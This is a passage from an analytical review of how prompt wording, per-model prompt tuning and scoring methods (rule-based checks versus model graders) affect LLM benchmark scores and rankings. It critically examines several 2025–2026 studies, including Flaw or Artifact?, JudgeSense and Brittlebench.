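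Taking each model's best result raised scores by an average of six percentage points and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. Three pairs of models that swapped places are shown here.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
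| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.7%, 35.3% |

Claude's final lead on MedCalc-Bench is well within the margin of error, but the change that erased a 13-point gap exceeds that margin. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, though, the six models rank in the same order with their best prompts as with HELM's. The gap between first-place o3-mini and second-place Claude narrows from 6.1 points to 3.4.

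A single prompt asking every model to reason captured nearly all of the gain from optimising a separate prompt for each one. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% in DSPy's layout, 66.2% once the prompt asked for reasoning, and 66.3% with the optimisers. The gain did not extend to o3-mini, which reasons without being asked and did slightly worse when the prompt requested it, so HELM's prompt had mainly disadvantaged models that reason only on request.

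Optimising a prompt can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% when simply asked to reason and 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt, which was also below its score with HELM's own prompt. The search had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, far fewer than MIPROv2 is meant to have, so it may have picked a prompt that suited those few questions. Because the test questions were kept separate, they revealed the poor choice, although separating them could not stop the search from making it.

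The study offers less evidence about short factual questions. Its benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice or short reasoning tasks, and the gains were small on Medec, a test of finding errors in medical notes, where Aali and colleagues suspect that the models lacked the necessary knowledge. A better prompt can't supply a fact that a model never learned. On SimpleQA, optimising a prompt for the highest share of correct answers would soon produce an instruction to guess, but if each wrong answer lost a point, the result might be an instruction not to guess. Aali and colleagues also warn that open-ended tests usually need a model grader, so a search could fit the grader's preferences instead of improving the answers.

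### Unequal effort

Tuning favours the model that gets the most of it. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) shows how much the choice of method can matter by comparing Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU in three ways.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, always choosing the most probable token | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 answers with reasoning | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
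| 32 answers with "uncertainty routing" | 90.0% | 87.3% |

With uncertainty routing, the tester uses the most common of the 32 answers if enough of them agree, and otherwise uses the single most probable answer. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions, so GPT-4 received the same treatment as Gemini. But Google's researchers had proposed the method themselves, and it helped Gemini much more than GPT-4. With 32 reasoned answers and no routing, GPT-4 would have led by 2.3 points instead of trailing by 2.7.

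Ismithdeen and colleagues motivate their study by saying that published scores often show a model's best case with carefully selected prompts, but they don't measure how common this is. Even careful researchers can make uneven comparisons. Aali and colleagues tuned a prompt for the small model Qwen3 4B on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and raised its score from 65.4% to 78.8%. They then compared this with HELM's published scores for larger models, such as 81.7% for GPT-4o. Those scores come from HELM's standard prompts, so the results show how much tuning helped Qwen but not how close it is to GPT-4o.

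Supporters can answer that the remedy is to tune every model equally and report how much tuning was done. A tuning budget would need to specify the starting instruction, the optimiser, the number of trials, the tuning questions and any model that helps write the prompts. Aali and colleagues did much of this in their main study, giving every model the same optimisers and numbers of trials. They warn that their findings could encourage people to game leaderboards unless testers standardise the kinds of prompt allowed, report search budgets or summarise results over several prompts. In its guidance, the Network asks for a record of every change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. Agreement on such rules may take time. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST sought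 comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

Even with equal budgets, someone must decide which methods the search may try. Gemini and GPT-4 each had a budget of 32 answers, and the result depended on how the tester combined those answers. Testers could limit any advantage from that choice by letting each developer propose methods and then trying all of them on every model. They could also publish scores at several budgets, starting from zero, so that readers can see whether a model leads from the outset or only after a long search.

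Tuned scores also have an extra source of error, because an optimiser may find a different prompt if it starts from different random choices. Aali and colleagues ran each search once, so their margins of error reflect the choice of test questions but not the variation between searches. Measuring that variation would mean repeating the whole search several times for every model.

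## Whether the variation lies in the model or in the scoring

When rewording a prompt changes a score, the model may have answered differently, or it may have given the same right answer in a form that the scoring program rejected. Mizrahi and colleagues and the FormatSpread team mostly interpret their results the first way. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. If they are right, improving the scoring would do more to make comparisons fair than adding prompts would.

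### The problem of judging equivalence

The dispute stems from what Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models. The same idea can be expressed in many ways, so a tester needs a way to tell whether a model's answer means the same thing as the reference answer. The best automatic tools for this are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

Biderman and colleagues describe three common approaches to scoring. Testers can restrict the answers so that a program can check them, for example by listing options, requiring a fixed format or matching text. They can automate the comparison with older measures that count shared runs of words, or with a model grader. They can also pay people to mark the answers, but this is slow and expensive, and people make mistakes too. Most of the older evidence on prompt sensitivity comes from tests with restricted answers,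 while Hua and colleagues use a model grader.

### How scoring can create or hide a prompt effect

Let *a* be the share of questions a model really gets right with a given prompt. Let *m* be the share of right answers that the scoring rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

measured score = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with either of two prompts, and the scoring never accepts a wrong answer. With the first prompt, the model writes short answers, and the scoring rejects 5% of the right ones. With the second, it writes full sentences, and the scoring rejects half of the right ones. The measured scores are 76% and 40%, and the 36-point gap comes entirely from the scoring.

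For this to happen, the scoring has to make more mistakes with one prompt than with the other. If *m* and *f* are the same for both prompts, scoring errors make a real difference look smaller:

measured gap = (1 − *m* − *f*) × real gap

Poor scoring can therefore exaggerate or hide prompt sensitivity. Steadier scores are not necessarily more accurate, since a grader that accepted every answer would give the same score for every prompt.

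A side experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) clearly shows how scoring can exaggerate a difference in performance. The researchers compared a small model's answers with and without a wrong hint in the conversation. Their scoring program accepted 154 of 400 answers without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 points. When they read the rejected answers, they found that all were correct. The prompt had asked the model to cite its source, and the program had treated the citation mark as part of the answer. The model added the mark more often when it had the hint. After the researchers deleted the marks and reran the program, all 800 answers passed.

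Not every prompt effect disappears like this. In their main experiment, which used a model grader, Pagadala and colleagues gave the model Nemotron passages that contained the correct answer. A confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation still lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points, though this was a change of framing rather than a paraphrase.

Text matching rejects many correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers to open-ended questions. Exact matching had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference text, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. The study did not vary the prompt, so it shows that *m* can be large but not that it changes with wording. If *m* were 42%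 for every prompt, a real 10-point difference between prompts would be measured as 5.8 points.

Comparing the probabilities of listed options causes a different problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the options in ARC-Easy, the school science test. Some correct answers had originally been chosen because they were short, common phrases, and they lost that advantage when reworded. In another case, a small model chose the right electric charge only after "charge of -3" became "negative three charge". The variation lies partly in the model, because its probabilities depended on the phrasing, and partly in the scoring, which treated a preference for a phrase as knowledge of a fact.

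### What Hua and colleagues tested

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks:

- ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, which are multiple-choice science tests;
- NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a story or film script;
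- MATH, a set of maths problems;
- SimpleQA.

GPT-4o helped write 12 templates for each kind of test. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format. Every model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so little of the variation could come from chance.

The researchers then scored the results in two ways. The first was rule-based. For multiple-choice questions, it compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, it counted the words an answer shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference was "50 years". For MATH, it extracted the final answer and used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equal. The second method used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check the tested model's written answer against the question and the reference. SimpleQA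 has no official rule-based scoring, so the researchers used only the model grader for it.

The largest contrast was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under rule-based scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. The figures below are average rank correlations between pairs of templates.

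| Benchmark | Rules | Grader, same models | Grader, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

Rule-based scoring needs access to a model's probabilities, so on the three multiple-choice tests it covered only the four open models. NarrativeQA's texts are long, so that test covered only Llama 3.1 and the three commercial models.

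On MATH, a program that recognises equal expressions gave rankings as stable as the grader's, which suggests that the problem is crude rules rather than rules in general. The grader also reduced variation in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, so the effect does not depend on recent models having become steadier. The standard deviation fell from 0.141 under rules to 0.018 with the grader, and the average score rose from 37% to 56%, which suggests that the rules had missed many right answers.

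Gemma 2's scores on ARC-Challenge also look more like a breakdown in scoring than a gradual response to wording. For scores between 25%, which guessing would give, and 90%, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.33. The actual standard deviation, 0.28, is close to that, so most templates must have scored near one end or the other. Four of the 12 templates numbered the options instead of lettering them, and others asked for a whole sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". After a prompt like that, the likeliest next word is "I", and the probabilities of the option labels may mean very little. Hua and colleagues report the average and spread but not each template's score, so this explanation is a guess.

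### Problems with the figures

One of the study's figures can't be right. The text gives the range of Gemma 2's accuracy with the grader as 0.17, alongside the standard deviation of 0.005. For 12 scores with a range of *R*, the standard deviation is smallest when ten of them lie exactly halfway between the highest and the lowest:

smallest standard deviation = √(2 × (*R*/2)² / 12) = *R* / √24

For a range of 0.17, this is 0.035, seven times the 0.005 reported in the text. The range was probably 0.017, which would fit both the reported figure and the 0.0046 in one of the study's tables. For NarrativeQA, the text gives the rule-based rank correlation as 0.40, but the table has 0.59. Neither error changes the direction of the results, although the second makes the improvement on NarrativeQA uncertain.

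A more serious problem is the comparison between four and seven models. The three commercial models are probably stronger than the open ones on most of these tests, and a model that is far ahead stays ahead with any template. Suppose the top three never change places, while the other four come out in a random order each time. For the four, the average rank correlation is zero and Σ*d*² averages 10. For all seven:

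ρ = 1 − (6 × 10) / (7 × 48) = 0.82

So a correlation above 0.8 among seven models is possible even when the order of four of them is random. On GPQA Diamond, the grader raises the correlation for the same four models from 0.15 to 0.50, which is a real improvement but still too low for a stable ranking. Most of the remaining rise to 0.90 could come from adding the stronger models.

SimpleQA's 0.81 also comes from seven models. It is about what one would see if the small models ranked at random, though Hua and colleagues present it as a sign of stability. Changes among the top three would also lower the figure, so it doesn't show that the small models did rank at random. Small open models tend to score very low on SimpleQA, and a few questions may be enough to reorder them.

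SimpleQA is the purest open-ended test of the six, but it provides the least evidence for the argument because it has no rule-based score with which to show that the grader reduced sensitivity. The templates also left the questions unchanged. One was the bare question, and each of the other 11 put a sentence in front of it, such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question." The experiment therefore tests whether a decorative opening matters, and it provides little evidence about what happens when people ask the question in their own words.

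Finally, switching to the grader also changed which output was scored. In the multiple-choice tests, the rule-based method used the probabilities the model gave to the options, while the grader marked an answer the model had written. Some of the difference in results may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it can write freely.

### Answers that changed under human marking

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark, for each benchmark, one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The students' majority mark usually matched the grader's. The researchers then checked whether all 12 answers to each question had received the same mark.

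| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same mark on all 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates barely affect whether an answer is correct. But for the other 27% of questions, human markers, with no scoring rule involved, judged the answer right under some templates and wrong under others. Marking mistakes may account for some of these changes, especially on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed least.

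The 88% for SimpleQA may overstate the model's stability, because a model that can't answer a question will be wrong under every template, which counts as full agreement. The other 12% are six of the 50 questions. If GPT-4.1 mini typically got ten of the 50 right, six unstable questions would be many compared with the number it answered correctly.

Both results can be true because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. Gemma 2's total score on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, yet 14% of the questions in the human check changed between right and wrong. The same happened in the SimpleQA results of Faghih and colleagues, where GPT-4.1's score fell by 13.3 points, to 25.0%, when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly under all nine wordings.

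Mistakes by the model grader seem too rare to explain that drop. Wei and colleagues disagreed with 0.67% of the SimpleQA grades they checked by hand. If the grader wrongly rejected correct answers at that rate, independently each time, about 6% of the questions a model answered correctly under all nine wordings would have at least one answer marked wrong (1 − 0.9933⁹). This would lower a true figure of 26.6% to 25.0%, which accounts for 1.6 of the 13.3 points. Most of the rest must come from the model or from faulty paraphrases.

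The evidence so far supports Hua and colleagues on total scores in multiple-choice tests, where crude scoring produced some of the largest swings. It doesn't support the stronger claim that wording hardly affects individual answers.

### Whether graders depend on their own prompts

A model grader's marks may also depend on how the tester words the grading prompt. Hua and colleagues tested the choice of grading model instead. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly the same average scores and rankings, but in one case the choice of grader changed how sensitive a model appeared to be to the prompt template. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own answers, the standard deviation of its scores across templates was 0.020, four times the 0.005 found when GPT-4o mini graded them.

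Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of the grading prompt directly. They gave 25 graders 880 human-labeled items from existing collections. Each item had two instructions meant to elicit the same decision. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

A grader may disagree with itself even when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore used each instruction twice and subtracted:

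cost of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, always repeated its verdict when the prompt was identical, but gave different verdicts on 12 of 250 factual statements when the wording changed, a drop in agreement of 4.8 percentage points. The averages below leave out results where a grader repeated its verdict on identical prompts less than 90% of the time, because rewording can lower such a grader's agreement only a little further.

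| Task | Average cost of rewording | Clearly larger than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points | Yes |
| Judging whether a statement is true | −5.7 points | Yes |
| Choosing the response people preferred | −4.5 points | Not established |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | −3.4 points | Not established |

The last column accounts for similarities between graders from the same company. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose the 2-point threshold after seeing the first grader's results, so it is a rough standard.

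Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a grader more ways to change its rating. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss from rewording fell to 7.4 points. The loss also varied widely between graders. On factual statements, it was 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 14.0 for Magistral Small.

The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that its paired instructions are equivalent. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version with serious faults, one of which was a scoring artefact. Under one instruction, the grader had to say whether a response contained errors, so "NO" meant that the response was accurate. The researchers scored this as a disagreement with "YES" on the opposite question, even when the grader had been right both times.

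The factual task also differs from marking SimpleQA because the grader had to judge answers without a reference. Comparing an answer such as "Michio Sugeno" with a reference should leave less room for doubt.

Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work as a reply to Hua and colleagues, since a grader that removes one kind of sensitivity may introduce another. The two findings are compatible because Hua and colleagues kept the grading prompt fixed while they varied the answering prompt, so a change in the grader's instructions could not have caused or hidden the differences they measured. A grader's sensitivity matters more when two laboratories mark the same benchmark with different grading prompts. The difference in wording may then change several percent of the marks, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel in the total.

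### Grading short factual answers

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the SimpleQA setting. In one of its tasks, five grading models compared answers with a reference and rated their correctness from 1 to 5. Each model used an original prompt and four rewordings. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

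Repeating an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89 across the tests, and people who followed the reworded instructions reached 0.80. When the model graders rated correctness with the five prompts, kappa averaged only 0.47. It ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B, so rewording had almost no effect on at least one grader.

Subasic and colleagues also ranked four models by the marks their answers received. On questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6 Plus from first to fourth, depending on the grading prompt. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.18. The researchers conclude that the choice of prompt can decide which model looks best.

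But correctness on SQuAD v2 was one of only two cases in which the graders' agreement was above 0.61, a common minimum for human annotation. Some of the most consistent marks would be unlikely to produce the least stable ranking unless the four models were nearly tied. With 100 answers per task, a few changed marks could then reorder them. The test may have been too small to separate the models, whatever the grading prompt.

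SimpleQA's three grades probably leave less room for this kind of drift than a five-point scale. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used a grading prompt adapted from SimpleQA's and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 as graders on 4,160 short answers. The two models agreed on 98.2% of them, and most of the disagreements involved answers that Gemini had labelled as partly right or as fitting no category. This is good evidence that the choice between two strong graders matters little for short answers, but the comparison didn't test a change in the grading prompt.

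A grader is most likely to be inconsistent when the answer is long or hedged. To find such cases, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature (2.0). They then revised the grader's prompt to handle the kinds of answer that received different grades. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instead added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader is unsure whether the answer matches the reference, and reports that this improved the grader's accuracy.

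Revisions to the grader's prompt can have large effects. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, found that the SimpleQA grader too often marked irrelevant answers, garbled answers and unwarranted refusals as "not attempted". For one reasoning model's answers, adding examples of these to the prompt raised the grader's agreement with human experts on "not attempted" versus "incorrect" from 75.3% to 97.6%.

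If a grader confuses wrong answers with questions not attempted, the share of correct answers stays the same but the F-score changes. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and does not attempt 20. Its F-score is 60/180, or 33.3. If the grader moves 15 of the wrong answers to "not attempted", the score becomes 60/165, or 36.4, and the model appears to have improved by three points.

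The Korean researchers changed the substance of the grader's instructions, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing. The same is true of *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), which studied model graders for computer-science exams. A short preamble asking for strict marking made the marks of 14 out of 17 open models unusable. Two sentences about withholding credit, one of which was "never give partial credit", caused this, rather than the harsh tone. For short factual answers, the main risk may therefore be that two grading prompts set different rules. Wei and colleagues tell their grader to accept "115k" and reject "113k" when the reference is 120,000. A shorter prompt that omits this example leaves the cutoff to the grader.

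Even a careful grader depends on the reference answers. Feng and colleagues had three models grade fresh answers to trivia questions using only the references, and compared the results with human judgements of the facts. The models gave correct answers 16% to 20% less credit than they deserved, often because the references were incomplete or out of date. These errors lower the score, but they would probably recur whenever the tested model gives the same answer, so they should add little to prompt sensitivity.

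### What would settle the matter

The most direct test would be to score the original answers again. Habba and colleagues' DOVE dataset would allow this for multiple-choice questions. Studies that recorded only option probabilities have no written answers to score, so someone would have to run those models again with the same templates.

A convincing version would go through these steps:

1. Collect answers to the same questions under every template, with several runs per template to show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.
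2. Mark every answer with the study's original rules.
3. Mark every answer again with a model grader, using several equivalent grading prompts and repeating each one.
4. Have people mark a sample of the answers without knowing which template produced them.
5. Compare the differences between templates under each kind of marking, after subtracting the variation between repeated runs.

People would need to mark only some of the answers. Feng and colleagues obtained human labels for 400 of their 998 answers. They chose all 167 that their own grader marked differently from at least one of the three other graders, plus a random 233 of the remainder, and weighted the results to represent the full set. The same approach would concentrate human effort on the answers where the choice of marking matters.

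If two templates differ by 20 points under the original scoring rules but by only 4 when people mark the answers, the scoring produced 16 of those points. If they still differ by 18, nearly all of the gap comes from the model. The researchers would also need to report how many questions changed between right and wrong.

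## Whether wording still changes scores and rankings in recent models

Most of the large prompt effects in earlier studies came from small or old models, so stronger models may no longer show them. Tests from 2026 seem to give mixed results. In some, a recent model loses several points, or up to a tenth of its right answers, when the wording changes, while in others there is almost no change.

### Fifteen edits to multiple-choice questions

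Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran the broadest of these tests. The researchers, most of them at Meta, edited the questions of existing benchmarks in 15 ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. The edits fall into four groups:

- *Word-level noise*: typing errors, missing small words such as "of", extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- *Padding*: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
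- *Added text*: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrase*: three rewordings by GPT-4o, one of which changes the vocabulary, one the sentence structure, and one whatever GPT-4o chooses.

GPT-5 judged that only five of 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of word-level noise had lost something essential, for example because a split had broken up "greater than".

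The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. For each group of edits, the table shows how many percentage points the score fell from the clean score under the most harmful edit, averaged over the benchmarks. The prompts contained no examples.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
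| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level noise lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as the open models', but the noise was heavy. Claude's 6.49-point drop came from an edit that inserts up to ten spaces after roughly every tenth character, which breaks many words apart. GPT-5's 9.32-point drop came from a setting that gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error, a rate few people reach. Lighter noise lowered Claude's score much less, by 0.2 points for extra spaces around punctuation and 1.9 for merged or split words. In two open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the researchers added more typing errors, so a figure for sensitivity to typos is hard to interpret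 without the number of typos.

Paraphrasing lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5. Oddly, GPT-5's score fell by between 3.5 and 5.7 points under each of ten very different edits, from extra spaces around punctuation to a persona, but by less than one point under padding. Such similar losses may have a shared cause other than the wording, such as some difference between the runs, though this is a guess. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the loss from paraphrasing was 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5 and 0 to 1.5 points for Claude.

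### What the edits did to rankings

A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That sounds worse than it is, because any swap counts. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.94

Two separate swaps lower the correlation to 0.89, and three lower it to 0.83. The average correlation after a paraphrase was between 0.84 and 0.89, about what two or three such swaps would produce. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt lowered the correlation more, to 0.67 and 0.63.

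Some of the models also had similar scores, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which differed by only 1.7 points on average. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and don't report how often the rankings change when the prompt stays the same, so an unknown part of the 63% is due to chance.

Of the two commercial models in this set-up, Claude had a higher average score than GPT-5 on the clean questions and under all 15 edits, but the size of its lead varied considerably. Claude led by 4.7 points on the clean questions, and its lead under the edits ranged from 2.7 points with the inserted spaces to 10.0 with one of the paraphrases.

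### Reasoning, chance and the answer letter

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, helped only slightly. On questions with three kinds of word-level noise, Claude lost 2.79 points without it and 2.38 points with it. This 0.41-point difference is statistically significant because the analysis covered almost 250,000 answers.

Even without the reasoning, Claude's score fell much less here than in the main results, where the same three edits lowered it by 4.3 to 6.5 points. This may be because this analysis pooled all the questions, so the largest benchmarks counted most, and because it left out questions where the program could not extract an answer. In the main test, models had to put their answer letter inside a special tag, and a missing tag presumably counted as a wrong answer. Part of the larger loss may therefore come from formatting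 failures like those that Hua and colleagues blamed for earlier findings.

Romanou and colleagues found that edits to the prompts accounted for about half of the variance in scores for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so this share includes variation that would have occurred without the edits, and they call it an upper bound. Harsher edits would also increase the share.

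### Brittlebench's tests of free answers

An appendix reports results for two open models on two benchmarks that require written answers, HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school maths). On HumanEval, word-level noise lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code would not run. This failure could hardly happen with a question whose answer is a name.

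In maths, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added text raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both models' scores on the unedited prompts look low, since *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports 93.4% on the same benchmark for Phi-4, a smaller model. The standard scoring extracts the final number by fixed rules, so it may have missed right answers in an unexpected format, and the edits may have changed how often that happened. Neither benchmark tests factual recall, and the appendix has no separate result for paraphrase.

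### A null result on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI concludes that the prompt now typically has little effect on reasoning models in simple benchmarks. It compared how four common code libraries run GPQA Diamond, and no two used the same template. Two of the four asked the model to think step by step, and default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

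Six points would separate many neighbouring models in a ranking, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. For a score of 77%, the standard error is:

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or 3 points

If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a six-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors. Picking the highest and lowest of several scores widens the expected gap. With four equally good settings, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.06 times the standard error of a single score, or about 6 points.

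This calculation slightly overstates the noise because it includes variation from the choice of questions, which were the same in every setting. But scores varied over a similar range when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything, which is more direct evidence that chance could explain the result.

The test can't show that the prompt has no effect. A tester would need about 3,100 answers per setting, or 16 runs of the benchmark, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points. The result rules out swings of 20 or 30 points for this model, but the test could have missed an effect as large as GPT-5's loss from paraphrase in *Brittlebench*.

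Epoch AI limits its conclusion to simple benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where models act as agents to fix software bugs, switching the scaffold (the program that supplies an agent's prompts and tools) changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that are easy for people. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants.

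The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every family of four prompts. When a family counted only if the model was right every time, they solved 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this requires 16 right answers, four on each prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of prompts right on a single try and 92.4% of families right every time.

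If Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed far fewer families:

0.978¹⁶ = 70%

Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a few families that it often gets wrong, while it answers most of the others reliably.

The 86% does not measure sensitivity to wording, because a model can fail a family by giving a different answer to an identical prompt, and the variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the words. An original prompt entered the exam only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and 228 are text only.

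Passing all 16 is hard for people too. Faisal reports that the human raters who checked the original prompts averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The exam still shows that a single-try score near 100% can hide unreliable answers, even in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Paraphrases of factual questions

Only a few 2026 studies reworded free-form factual questions, the case closest to SimpleQA. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. During training, the small model earned a reward when a paraphrase led Qwen2.5 3B to a wrong answer, and nothing if a judge decided that the meaning had changed. The researchers then counted how many of the questions each tested model had originally answered correctly it got wrong when they were paraphrased. SimpleQuestions and PopQA are collections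 of short factual questions. In each pair of figures, the first is for failures on a single paraphrase, and the second is for failures on at least one of five.

| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% / 87% | 38% / 82% | 48% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% / 50% | 50% / 65% | 42% / 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% / 26% | 8% / 18% | 6% / 15% |

GPT-5 is much steadier than the other models, but a single paraphrase from a smaller version of the generator still caused losses of 4.5% to 9.8%. The generator was built to cause failures, so the measured losses probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording.

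The count also leaves out wrong answers that became right when the question was paraphrased. On SimpleQuestions, GPT-5 got 54.9% of the original questions right, and losing a tenth of those would lower its score by about 5.4 points. But if the paraphrases also turned 12% of its wrong answers right, its score would not change. Some of the right answers would also have been wrong on a second try with the same wording, and the reported loss does not account for this.

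*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effect of wording from chance. It gave four models questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, each in seven equivalent wordings, and ran each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording, so chance could account for more than a third of the apparent sensitivity, but not all of it. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, which are now old.

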